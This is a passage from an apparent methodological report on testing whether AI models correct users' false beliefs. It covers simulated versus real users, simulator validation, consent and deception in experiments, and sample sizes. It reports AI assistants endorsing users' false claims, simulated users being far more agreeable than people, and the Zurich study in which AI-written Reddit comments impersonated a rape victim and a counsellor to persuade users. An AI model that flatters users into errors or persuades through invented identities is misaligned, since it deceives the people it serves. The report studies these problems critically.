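Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model. Huang did not plan this analysis in advance, but it matters most for corrections.

| What the assistant did | Real users objected | Luna objected |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly challenged the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly challenged the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
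| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever, while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was simulating that user, objected that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system, and so refuted the position it was meant to hold.

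The first and last rows of the table are the relevant ones for testing responses to false premises, because in both the user is wrong and the assistant either corrects or endorses the error. Real users objected to the correction more than to the endorsement, by 7 points, while Luna objected more to the endorsement, by 37 points. The stance gap for users who are wrong is therefore about −0.44, much worse than the headline figure. A company using this simulator could conclude that agreeing with false claims does little harm, because its simulated users would catch most of the errors.

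Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of objections closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to the assistant's stance. Huang also told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With that instruction, Luna's objection rates for challenges and endorsements differed by 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in that sample. But Luna still objected to 52.0% of the challenges judged wrong, barely down from 53.7%. The instruction mainly stopped it from contradicting its own position. The prompt also named the behaviour being tested, so Luna may just have been following instructions.

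The headline gap (D) of −0.12 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), and Huang did not count these as objections. A language model reread 40 of them and classed about half as insistence in other words. If about half of all such messages are counted as objections, D shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05, and if all of them are, it becomes +0.03. The result also depends on the judge. The main judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the simulators, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 100 conversations gave a D of +0.02. No person labelled the messages under the study's own definitions.

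The pattern in the second table held under every definition of objecting that Huang tried. However, two models agreed only moderately on whether the assistant was right (kappa 0.52). When Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness for a sample of challenges, real users also objected more often to the wrong challenges (26.6%) than to the correct ones (13.8%). Some of what seems peculiar to Luna may therefore be an exaggerated form of what people do.

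The study didn't assign challenges at random either, so the challenged and endorsed users may have differed in other ways. It also selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of real users objected, about the same as after an endorsement. That sample is small, but most pushback from assistants is indirect, and real users may hardly react to it.

### What users write after a correction

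Chat logs record what real users do, without a simulator, but they are hard to use for counting how often people accept a correction because people rarely say so. In Huang's data, 2.1% of users who replied to a challenge acknowledged it in their next message, compared with 5.5% after an endorsement. Another 20.5% objected to the challenge, and the remaining 77% or so asked for something else, restated the request or carried on with the task.

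Some users who don't object will have accepted the correction, while others will have ignored it or never noticed it. Users who leave are even harder to interpret. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, but the sunspot student, who copied three phrases and closed the window, would look the same in the log whether or not the correction had worked. Counting objections as failures and everything else as success would make nearly every correction look effective.

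A later message can be better evidence. If the student later asks for papers on "the eleven-year cycle", the correction has at least affected that request. An evaluator could count such changes, but should compare them with conversations where the assistant was randomly assigned not to correct the error, because people also find the right figure elsewhere.

Simulated users acknowledge challenges more readily than people do. Luna, a simulated user, acknowledged 15.9% of them, nearly eight times the human rate. A detector of accepted corrections trained on simulated chats would learn to look for sentences that real users almost never write.

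### Simulated and real changes of mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of simulated and human belief change, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. They then had six models simulate each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real first rating.

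When given a person's real first rating, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in one direction. When the models had to invent the first rating from the persona, all six failed on both the starting beliefs and the beliefs after reading. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. For simulating a student in the sunspot example, a real student's rating of the hundred-year claim is therefore far more important than an age and a personality type.

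Some of the improvement is to be expected, though, because most people's second rating is close to their first, and a simulator given the first rating can get close to the second by repeating it. A fair test would compare the simulator with a baseline that predicts nobody changes their mind.

The lack of overall bias also hides errors that cancel out. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, differences between models and people reappeared. The wording of the statement also affected some models in ways it did not affect people. Participants who saw a statement in favour of basic income lowered their support by 0.43 points after reading the comments, and those who saw the opposite statement lowered it by 0.36. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the falls were 0.54 and about 0.05. This model had the smallest average error of the six, but an evaluator relying on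 it would have estimated a wording effect about seven times as large as the one in people.

Models also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. If ten people each rate a false claim at 80 and a correction lowers only two of those ratings, both to 30, a simulator that lowers all ten to 70 gets the average right but misses the two people who stopped believing the claim. The models also predicted poorly what persuades people. Their rankings of the comments by convincingness were essentially unrelated to the participants' rankings.

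Errors could grow over repeated rounds, as small errors in each round become the starting beliefs of the next. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They did not test it over several rounds, but the failure with invented starting beliefs suggests that an evaluator shouldn't chain five simulated exchanges after validating only one.

Proma and colleagues found similar problems in an experiment where people saw others' opinions. They built simulated versions of 341 participants who had rated statements on immigration or on oil and fuel. Even for the best of 12 models, the correlation between simulated and real starting beliefs was only 0.31. Models with built-in reasoning gave the statements an average rating of 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with the human average of 2.25. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have given low ratings to claims they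 could identify as false, much as Luna did.

On average, people changed their ratings less than the models did. Proma and colleagues also measured conformity by correlating each change with the distance between the starting rating and the average opinion on display. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The starting rating is subtracted in both quantities, though, so random noise in it creates a positive correlation even without social influence. The models were fairly small open ones with personas that had little detail, and stronger models might do better.

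*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated users with real posters on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same posts that had not, then asked eight models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view. The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from a kappa of 0.079 to 0.178. Since half of the replies had earned a delta, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

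A small change to the prompt greatly changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster. When it was asked as an outside observer whether the poster would be persuaded, it said yes to about 20%. An evaluator could therefore get very different success rates for a correction by choosing one prompt or the other.

The models also responded to different features than people did. Replies that introduced new material or used definite language persuaded people more often. The models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, and definite language had no measurable effect on them. Its effect on people was small, but a simulator that doesn't reproduce it is a poor tool for comparing a correction worded "is false" with one worded "is an oversimplification".

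The models' limitations do not fully explain the low agreement. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post, and the study did not test how well a human stranger would have predicted the deltas. Some posters may have changed their minds without awarding a delta. Unlike someone whose request for search terms contains a false premise, the posters had also asked strangers to argue with them.

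### Why realistic answers can give wrong effects

It is easier to check that a simulator's answers are realistic than that its treatment effects are accurate. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether realistic simulators also estimate effects accurately. They used a climate experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 messages or to none. Three models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on a task that led to tree planting.

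The models predicted people's answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data. Their average errors were 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, against 23.0 and 23.7 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, errors in predicting answers were barely related to errors in estimating effects (a correlation of 0.10).

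Tuning the simulator for realism could even make its estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the answers of six similar people to the prompt, all three models predicted individual answers better, but the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which made the models reason through values and beliefs first, improved the estimated effects in eight of nine cases without consistently improving realism.

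Action was the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the task was only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. Because the models overstated the link between belief and action, an evaluator who used them to predict action would tend to find that any correction that changed beliefs also changed behaviour. The three models were lightweight, and newer ones may do better, but evaluators would have to test them on treatment effects.

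A deeper problem, described by Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) in *The Illusion of Intervention*, is that the treatment can change who the simulated person is. In a real experiment, people's characteristics are already set when they are randomly assigned to a treatment. A language model instead fills in a character from everything in its prompt, including the treatment. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches talking to "a 30-year-old man". The model may play a serious athlete for a coach who uses technical language and someone less active for a coach who speaks in general terms. A difference in the men's satisfaction could then come from differences between the men rather than between the coaches.

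The same could happen with corrections. Suppose that students are either stubborn or open-minded, in equal numbers, and that any correction lowers belief by 5 points in stubborn students and 25 in open-minded ones. Blunt and gentle corrections then work equally well, with an average effect of 15 points. But suppose a blunt correction leads the model to play a stubborn student 80% of the time, and a gentle one only 20% of the time. The simulated effects would be

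blunt: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points

gentle: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 points.

The gentle correction appears more than twice as effective, although the wording actually makes no difference. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Researchers can look for this by asking about things that the treatment can't have changed, which statisticians call negative control outcomes. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about their race, citizenship and political party after conversations with an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. They measured the shift with the total variation distance:

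TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share giving it in condition 1 − share giving it in condition 0|

If 60% of simulated students say they took physics at school after a blunt correction and 45% say so after a gentle one, the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.15. In a real randomised experiment, the distance would be close to zero, though not exactly zero in a finite sample. Lin and colleagues found substantial shifts of this kind in most of the models they tested.

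As a partial remedy, they asked the simulated user for more details, wrote them into the persona and ran both conditions again with the same details. Questions closely related to the topic usually reduced the shifts. General demographic details such as region, income and education sometimes increased them. This fits the finding by Pohl and colleagues that the starting belief helps and demographics do not. But some unstated trait, such as stubbornness, can always still vary.

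### Where simulations have worked

Simulated users match people better on simpler questions, such as which AI model people like best. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, held its own conversations with the same models and ranked them too. The simulated and human rankings put the models in the same order, and the strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98 between the two.

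A correlation across four models is not a demanding test, and the simulation was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. The simulated users picked a participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also chose the first model in the prompt in 44.9% of cases and the last in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias helped each model equally and didn't ruin the overall ranking. If an evaluator always showed the plain correction first and the tactful one second, the same bias would favour the plain one.

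Simulated users were also much more agreeable than real users, scoring 3.41 versus 1.18 on a 1-to-10 scale of flattery and unwarranted agreement. This difference matters a great deal when a study measures whether someone gives up a false belief, though it may matter little when comparing models by popularity.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews larger comparisons. Simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.85 in a collection of 70 experiments and 0.5 in a collection of 156, so models can often distinguish larger effects from smaller ones, though they tend to exaggerate the size of both. In the larger collection, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Tests with such a simulator will usually detect an effect when a correction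 works, but will often show one when it doesn't.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

Together, these failures suggest what a simulator should have to pass before anyone uses it to study corrections.

1. *Choose a randomised human experiment as the benchmark.* It should use similar users, errors and outcomes, and the model shouldn't have seen its results in training. Unpublished data are safest.
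2. *Include a condition that did not work on people.* In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), discussing a financial misconception with an AI that wasn't trying to correct it changed beliefs no more than an unrelated task did. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of facts did, so the list achieved only about one point more than the chat about pets. A simulator that gives up its belief after any mention of evidence would fail here.
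3. *Match the simulated participants to real ones.* Give each the starting belief of a real participant, and whatever that person knew about the topic, but no information from after the exchange.
4. *Set a tolerance and compare treatment effects.* If an error of 3 points is acceptable, the whole confidence interval for the simulated effect minus the human effect should lie between −3 and 3. A difference that is merely "not significant" is no pass, since a small study will rarely find one. Do this separately for beliefs and actions, and for claims that are true and false.
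5. *Check that the simulated people stay the same.* Ask about their schooling or politics in every condition, and compare any shift with the shift between two runs of the same condition.
6. *Change things that shouldn't matter.* Shuffle the order of options, reword the prompt and use several models. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing only the model that played the user moved an AI agent's success rate by almost 9 percentage points. Picking the most capable model is no shortcut, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people.
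7. *Test the final version on conditions that played no part in tuning it.* Repeat the test whenever the simulator's underlying model changes.

When a simulator passes a benchmark, the result applies only to the kinds of reply, user and outcome that the benchmark covers. A simulator validated on ratings taken just after an exchange hasn't been tested on retention. It doesn't forget anything over two months, and the researcher can only write "two months have passed" in the prompt. Passing also doesn't make the simulator a safe source of training rewards, because training will push the assistant towards replies unlike those in the benchmark. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulators and then tested them with real people. The assistant trained with a role-playing model did badly, which the paper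 attributes to the simulator's unrealistic behaviour.

Within those limits, the safest use of simulated participants is to rehearse a study before running it with people. A rehearsal can reveal that a question is ambiguous or that the survey skips the second rating. Even an unvalidated simulator can help, because wrong predictions do little harm at this stage.

A simulator that has passed can also help choose what to test on people. A team with 30 ways of wording a correction could simulate them all and test the best four in a human experiment. The experiment should also include two that the simulator ranked near the bottom, as a small added check on the ranking. If people respond to those two just as well, the ranking didn't help the team choose.

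The most ambitious use is to combine simulated and human data in a single estimate, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. In its simplest form,

calibrated effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in a smaller sample where both are available.

Suppose a correction lowers belief by 22 points among 5,000 simulated students. In a separate experiment, it lowers belief by 13 points among 300 real students and by 20 points among simulated versions of those 300. The calibrated effect is 22 + (13 − 20) = 15 points. This adjustment removes the simulator's bias, provided the 300 are a random sample of the same population that the 5,000 represent.

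How much precision this adds depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals, which is what simulators have done worst at. If simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of r within each group, n real people can give the precision of at most n / (1 − r²) people, even with unlimited simulations and the best possible weighting. With a correlation of 0.3, 300 real students would give the precision of at most about 330. With a correlation of 0.8, they would give the precision of up to about 830, but no simulator in these comparisons has predicted who changes their mind that well.

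## Consent, deception and harm to participants

Even a simulator must be benchmarked against an experiment on real people, which raises an ethical problem. To find out whether a correction works, researchers must withhold it from some people, give them a weak version, or tell them they are right when they are wrong. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, about 75 people each read five replies that endorsed a false statement. A false belief about sunspots is unlikely to harm anyone before a short survey ends, but the same design could cause harm if the statements were about drug doses.

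Endorsing a participant's error is worse than leaving it uncorrected, because endorsement may strengthen the false belief, and the researcher is then responsible for that effect. It is also necessary less often, since a group that gets no correction is enough to show whether a correction works. Researchers need a group whose errors the AI endorses only if they want to know how much damage flattery does.

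### What researchers may conceal

Telling participants everything would change the results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with British participants, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that warnings can have a similar effect. A consent form that reveals the AI's aim can therefore act as a treatment. The problem is worse in studies of false premises, because a student who knows the study is about corrections will look for one.

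Researchers can often avoid this by describing the study truthfully but broadly. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who give the example of describing a misinformation study as one about news consumption. Similarly, the sunspot student could be told, "We are studying how people use AI for revision."

Saying something untrue is harder to justify. Most participants in *Just the Facts* read that the AI was neutral, although it had instructions to change their minds. This claim may have been unnecessary, since telling people the AI's aim made no clear difference to the result.

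Some research questions require deception. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied AI advisers with hidden incentives, and the study would have made little sense if participants had known about the incentives. The researchers obtained consent to the procedure, kept to everyday topics without extreme or illegal harms, and revealed the incentive at the end.

### What consent must cover

People can agree to take part without knowing the hypothesis, but they need to know that they are in a study, what they will have to do, what could go wrong and that they can leave. In a test of corrections, they should also know that some of what they read may be wrong. That warning could make the exchange less realistic by making everyone more careful, but every group gets it, so it doesn't favour one over another.

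The consent form should mention any follow-up without giving away the topic. It should also cover decisions with real consequences, because a persuasive AI can cost participants money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

Ethics committees sometimes let researchers go ahead without consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, set out the conditions in US regulations:

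- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Going without consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The research would not be practicable otherwise.
- Participants get the relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst adds that people should be able to withdraw their data once they learn of the study, and that researchers who work in a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would in a school.

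Few tests of corrections need such a waiver. Costello, Rabb and colleagues began their experiment about a week after the killing of Charlie Kirk, and their university's review board classed it as exempt. They still asked participants for consent first and debriefed them at the end.

### When withholding a correction is unacceptable

Researchers shouldn't delay a correction if the participant could come to serious harm in the meantime. For example, a user who wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together may take both that night.

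Medical trials show that withholding health information can be acceptable. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, clinicians in the control group never saw the software's alerts, even the serious ones. This was defensible because their patients got the care they would have had without the study, and nobody knew whether the alerts helped patients. The later trial found no clear benefit, so the uncertainty was genuine.

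A company could not use this defence if it switched off a medical correction its assistant already gives, because the control group would be worse off than without the study. The defence is also weak for an error that any clinician would recognise as an emergency. Researchers could show everyone the corrections for those errors and randomise only the rest. The results would then not cover the most dangerous errors, but evaluators can study those with simulated cases or by having clinicians review the replies.

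### Designs that reduce the conflict

| Design | How it protects participants | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the control group later | Nobody keeps the error for good | Any comparison after that date |
| Give everyone a correction, worded differently | Nobody goes without | Any estimate of how well correction works compared with none |
| Use low-stakes statements | An uncorrected error does little damage | Confidence that the result applies to beliefs that matter |
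| Invent the false claim | Nobody had relied on it, and it is easy to retract | The attachment people have to their own mistakes |
| Make the control group smaller | Fewer people go without | Some precision |

Researchers can delay correcting the control group only until people need the information. If the sunspot student's exam is in three weeks, students in a control group left uncorrected until a two-month follow-up could lose marks. The researchers would have to finish the study before the exam or choose a topic that isn't on it.

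Shrinking the control group costs less precision than one might expect. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the width of the confidence interval is proportional to

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Moving from 150 people in each group to 200 corrected and 100 uncorrected makes the interval only about 6% wider, while a third fewer people go without the correction.

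Asking about a falsehood can do some harm too. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which people answered 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories rose by 3% over the following weeks. The increase came mainly from questions that asked people to agree or disagree with a theory, and mostly disappeared when the question offered another explanation alongside it. An evaluator could therefore ask whether sunspots peak about every eleven years or every hundred. But seeing the correct answer as an option might weaken the control group's belief in the falsehood and make the correction look less effective.

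Sen and colleagues also recommend screening out people who are especially susceptible to misinformation. That is sensible when a study spreads a falsehood, but less so when it corrects one, because these are the people who most need corrections to work. It would be better to include them and leave out the affirming condition.

### How to debrief

A debriefing is a correction, so it can fail in the same ways. A message that only says the statements were false would probably do little, as the No Facts condition did in *Just the Facts*. The debriefing should therefore give the right answer and the reason for it.

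The debriefing should also tell participants that the AI had instructions to mislead them. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who had talked to the conspiracy-promoting AI reported more trust in AI than those who had talked to the debunking one. Correcting the conspiracy theory would not necessarily remove that misplaced trust.

Researchers rarely check whether a debriefing works, though they could do so by asking participants to rate their belief once more afterward. If participants still believe the falsehood more than they did at the start, they need a better explanation. People who quit halfway never reach the final page, so researchers should send them the debriefing separately. Since ordinary fact-checks seem to lose about half their effect in a week, researchers who have told participants something false should also consider sending a reminder.

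### Debriefing before a follow-up

An immediate debriefing spoils a later follow-up because it corrects the control group as well. Participants can't unlearn what they have been told, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which tested a chatbot with access to people's heart rate and pupil size, always ran the conversations without disclosure first. But the researchers then couldn't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the order of the conversations.

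If the false statements are harmless, the simplest solution is to debrief participants after the last survey. If waiting would be unsafe, researchers can give everyone the right answer immediately and explain the study's purpose later. The follow-up then compares people who received both the assistant's correction and the debriefing with people who received only the debriefing. This fairly tests whether the assistant's correction adds any lasting effect, but it no longer measures how much of the original effect lasts.

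### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. They posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview and counted the deltas the comments earned. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments.

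*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. For each post, language models produced 16 possible replies, a model picked one in a tournament, and that reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The users had not given informed consent, but the instructions for that model stated that they had, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

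The accounts also posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence of their study and the objections to it. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. The information scientist Casey Fiesler replied that manipulating people without their consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities, worried that members would no longer trust that they were debating with people.

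The researchers had a point about disclosure, since a label on each comment would have changed the test. But they could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The chance that the moderators would refuse was not a good reason to avoid asking. The researchers also did not need invented trauma to find out whether AI can persuade people. Hurst thought that the therapist persona alone would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, but admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

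The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The moderators, however, reported that the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

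The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025, more than five weeks after the researchers had contacted them. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

Horizons reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. Even if that is right, it reveals little about corrections, because a delta shows that someone changed their view, not that the new view was more accurate, and many of the AI's comments relied on made-up experiences.

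Researchers can study hidden persuasion without using a public forum. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different uses of a chatbot. In one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The persuasion was still covert, but the people exposed to it were participants in a study rather than people who had come to a forum to talk to one another.

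### Experiments by AI companies

Companies often test a new version of a product on a random share of users, who seldom know which version they have. The best-known controversy over such a test concerns a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, that altered the mix of positive and negative posts users saw. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the experiment involved more than 689,000 users and was defended at the time as complying with Facebook's data policy. Accepting a general policy is weak evidence of consent to a particular experiment, especially one designed to affect people's moods.

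A reasonable argument for product experiments is that an AI company could give a vaguer style of pushback to everyone without asking, so giving it to only half the users exposes fewer people and lets the company learn whether it does harm. This argument holds as long as the company would be willing to release either version and doesn't know which is better, so it doesn't justify making one version worse on purpose, for instance by having the assistant endorse false medical claims to see how many users believe them.

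Recent guidance covers academics more than companies. Sen and colleagues borrow from the ethics of medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, and recommend independent review and long-term checks for harm. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and disclosure of AI authorship, and to ban impersonation in places where people debate. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argues that companies probably run many more harmful experiments than scientists do, with less oversight, and calls for the public to know about experiments conducted on them. The Coalition doesn't give a count of these experiments, and nobody outside the companies could produce one without disclosure.

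A company testing pushback could tell users that it runs such experiments, let them opt out, keep safety corrections in every version, and publish the results.

### The privacy of belief data

A test of corrections can produce a record of someone's mistaken beliefs about their health, their politics or their employer, often in their own words. Removing the name may not make the record anonymous, since a person's account of why they distrust a particular hospital could identify them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand left free text, timestamps and detailed combinations of demographics out of their 2026 data archive, but still describe it as "deidentified, not anonymous".

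Without the conversation text, other researchers can't check how a model summarised a belief or whether its arguments were accurate. One compromise is to publish the ratings and let approved researchers read the conversations under an agreement not to identify anyone. Participants have to know before they start typing that other researchers may read what they write. Delayed follow-ups add a further risk, because researchers must keep a link between beliefs and contact details for months. They can store the two separately and destroy the link after the last survey.

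The Zurich researchers instead collected sensitive information by guessing it. Swissinfo reported that the canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling. A wrong guess about someone's ethnicity or politics can still harm them if it leaks, and people can't correct a profile they don't know exists.

### Whether beliefs are an evaluator's business

Some people will object that evaluators should not change what anyone believes. The usual reply is that assistants already change beliefs every day, and that nobody knows in which direction without measuring it.

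Kalla's result suggests that this reply can be overdone, since eight weeks of hidden argument moved people by the equivalent of about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. But those participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot discussed it only when the subject came up. People are probably easier to influence on facts they know little about. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, an AI that was always correct made people's factual judgements more accurate, and an AI that was wrong could presumably have made them less accurate.

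The reply justifies measuring the effects of what assistants already write, but not planting new falsehoods or treating one side of a dispute such as gun control as an error to correct. Evaluators can avoid most of the objection by testing claims with a well-documented answer and showing participants the evidence for it, so they can judge the correction for themselves.

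## Choosing a design: cost, sample size and strength of evidence

The table compares five ways to test which of two versions of an assistant corrects people better. The costs are estimates for a company at late-2026 prices and exclude staff time. The calculations follow.

| Design | What it observes | Cost of one comparison | Time needed | Main threat to validity | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
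| Response grading | The text of the reply | $50–450 | Hours | Readers may miss or reject the pushback | The new version pushes back more often on these prompts |
| Simulated users | A model's prediction of how people would respond | $10–130, plus about $8,000 once for validation | An afternoon, after validation | The model may respond to different things than people do | This wording is worth testing on people |
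| Immediate belief ratings | Stated belief minutes after the reply | $2,150 | Days | Paid participants may read more carefully than real users | The new version lowered belief in these false claims more |
| Behavioural measures | A choice or a recorded action | $3,300–13,400 | Days for a choice within the study, months for actions outside it | The action on record may not be the one that matters | More people acted on the correction |
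| Delayed follow-up | Belief or action weeks later | $3,600–14,400 | Weeks to months | People who return may differ from those who don't | The difference was still there on that date |

### How many people a comparison needs

The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose a team would change its assistant's wording to lower false beliefs by an extra 5 points, but not for less. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual formula gives

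people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power.

Asking people to rate their belief before the exchange as well as after it makes the study cheaper, because it needs fewer people. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, a regression that includes the first rating needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With an r of 0.6, that is 0.64 × 392 ≈ 251 per group. Subtracting one rating from the other would take 314. The 0.6 is an assumption, but the figures that Costello and colleagues report for the Baseline group in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* imply a correlation of about 0.55, which would raise the number only to about 274.

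A wider spread of ratings would affect the required sample size more. In Corbett and Tangen's study, ratings after the AI conversation or textbook passage had a standard deviation of 31 to 33 points. With a standard deviation of 32 points, each group would need about 411 people.

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the number of people required, so detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 1,000 people per group. A small study that finds "no difference" between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the single message lowered belief by about 2.8 points less than the full conversation. With around 350 people in each group, the comparison had 80% power only for differences of 4.6 points or more.

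Measuring a yes-or-no action usually takes a larger sample than measuring a rating. A researcher needs about 385 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who switch to the earlier train. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per group.

Asking each person about several statements can reduce the number of people needed. If each person rates k statements, and the remaining variation in their answers has a correlation of ρ between statements, the study needs (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k times as many people. With five statements and a ρ of 0.2 (another assumption), it needs about 90 people per group instead of 251. Participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* got through five replies in about 15 minutes, so sessions need not be much longer. But participants may guess the purpose of the study after the second or third correction, and a result based on five statements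 may not hold for others.

### Allowing for losses

If 25% of participants miss the follow-up, each group must start with 251 / 0.75 ≈ 335 people. Corbett and Tangen planned for a 25% loss, but only 8% to 20% of each group had dropped out by two months. A fading effect can increase the required sample size more than dropout does. If a 5-point difference has shrunk to 2.5 points by the follow-up, about 1,005 people per group must complete it, so with a 25% loss 1,340 must start.

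Screening can lose more people than attrition does. The first experiment of *Just the Facts* recruited 3,988 people and analysed 1,290, or about one in three. Nearly half of the recruits (1,828) did not describe a conspiracy theory. Another 297 failed or never reached the attention check, 163 did not reach the AI, and 96 rated their theory below 50. The other exclusions included 173 people in pilot conditions, but leaving them out of the count barely changes the ratio. At that rate, a study needs about 1,550 recruits for two groups of 251, or about 2,070 for two groups of 335.

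Researchers can avoid most of this loss if they don't need to study one particular kind of belief. Corbett and Tangen corrected whichever of 16 misconceptions each person believed most strongly, and had to exclude only six people for not believing any of them. Selecting each person's strongest misconception increases regression to the mean, which makes a control group even more necessary.

### Turning the numbers into money

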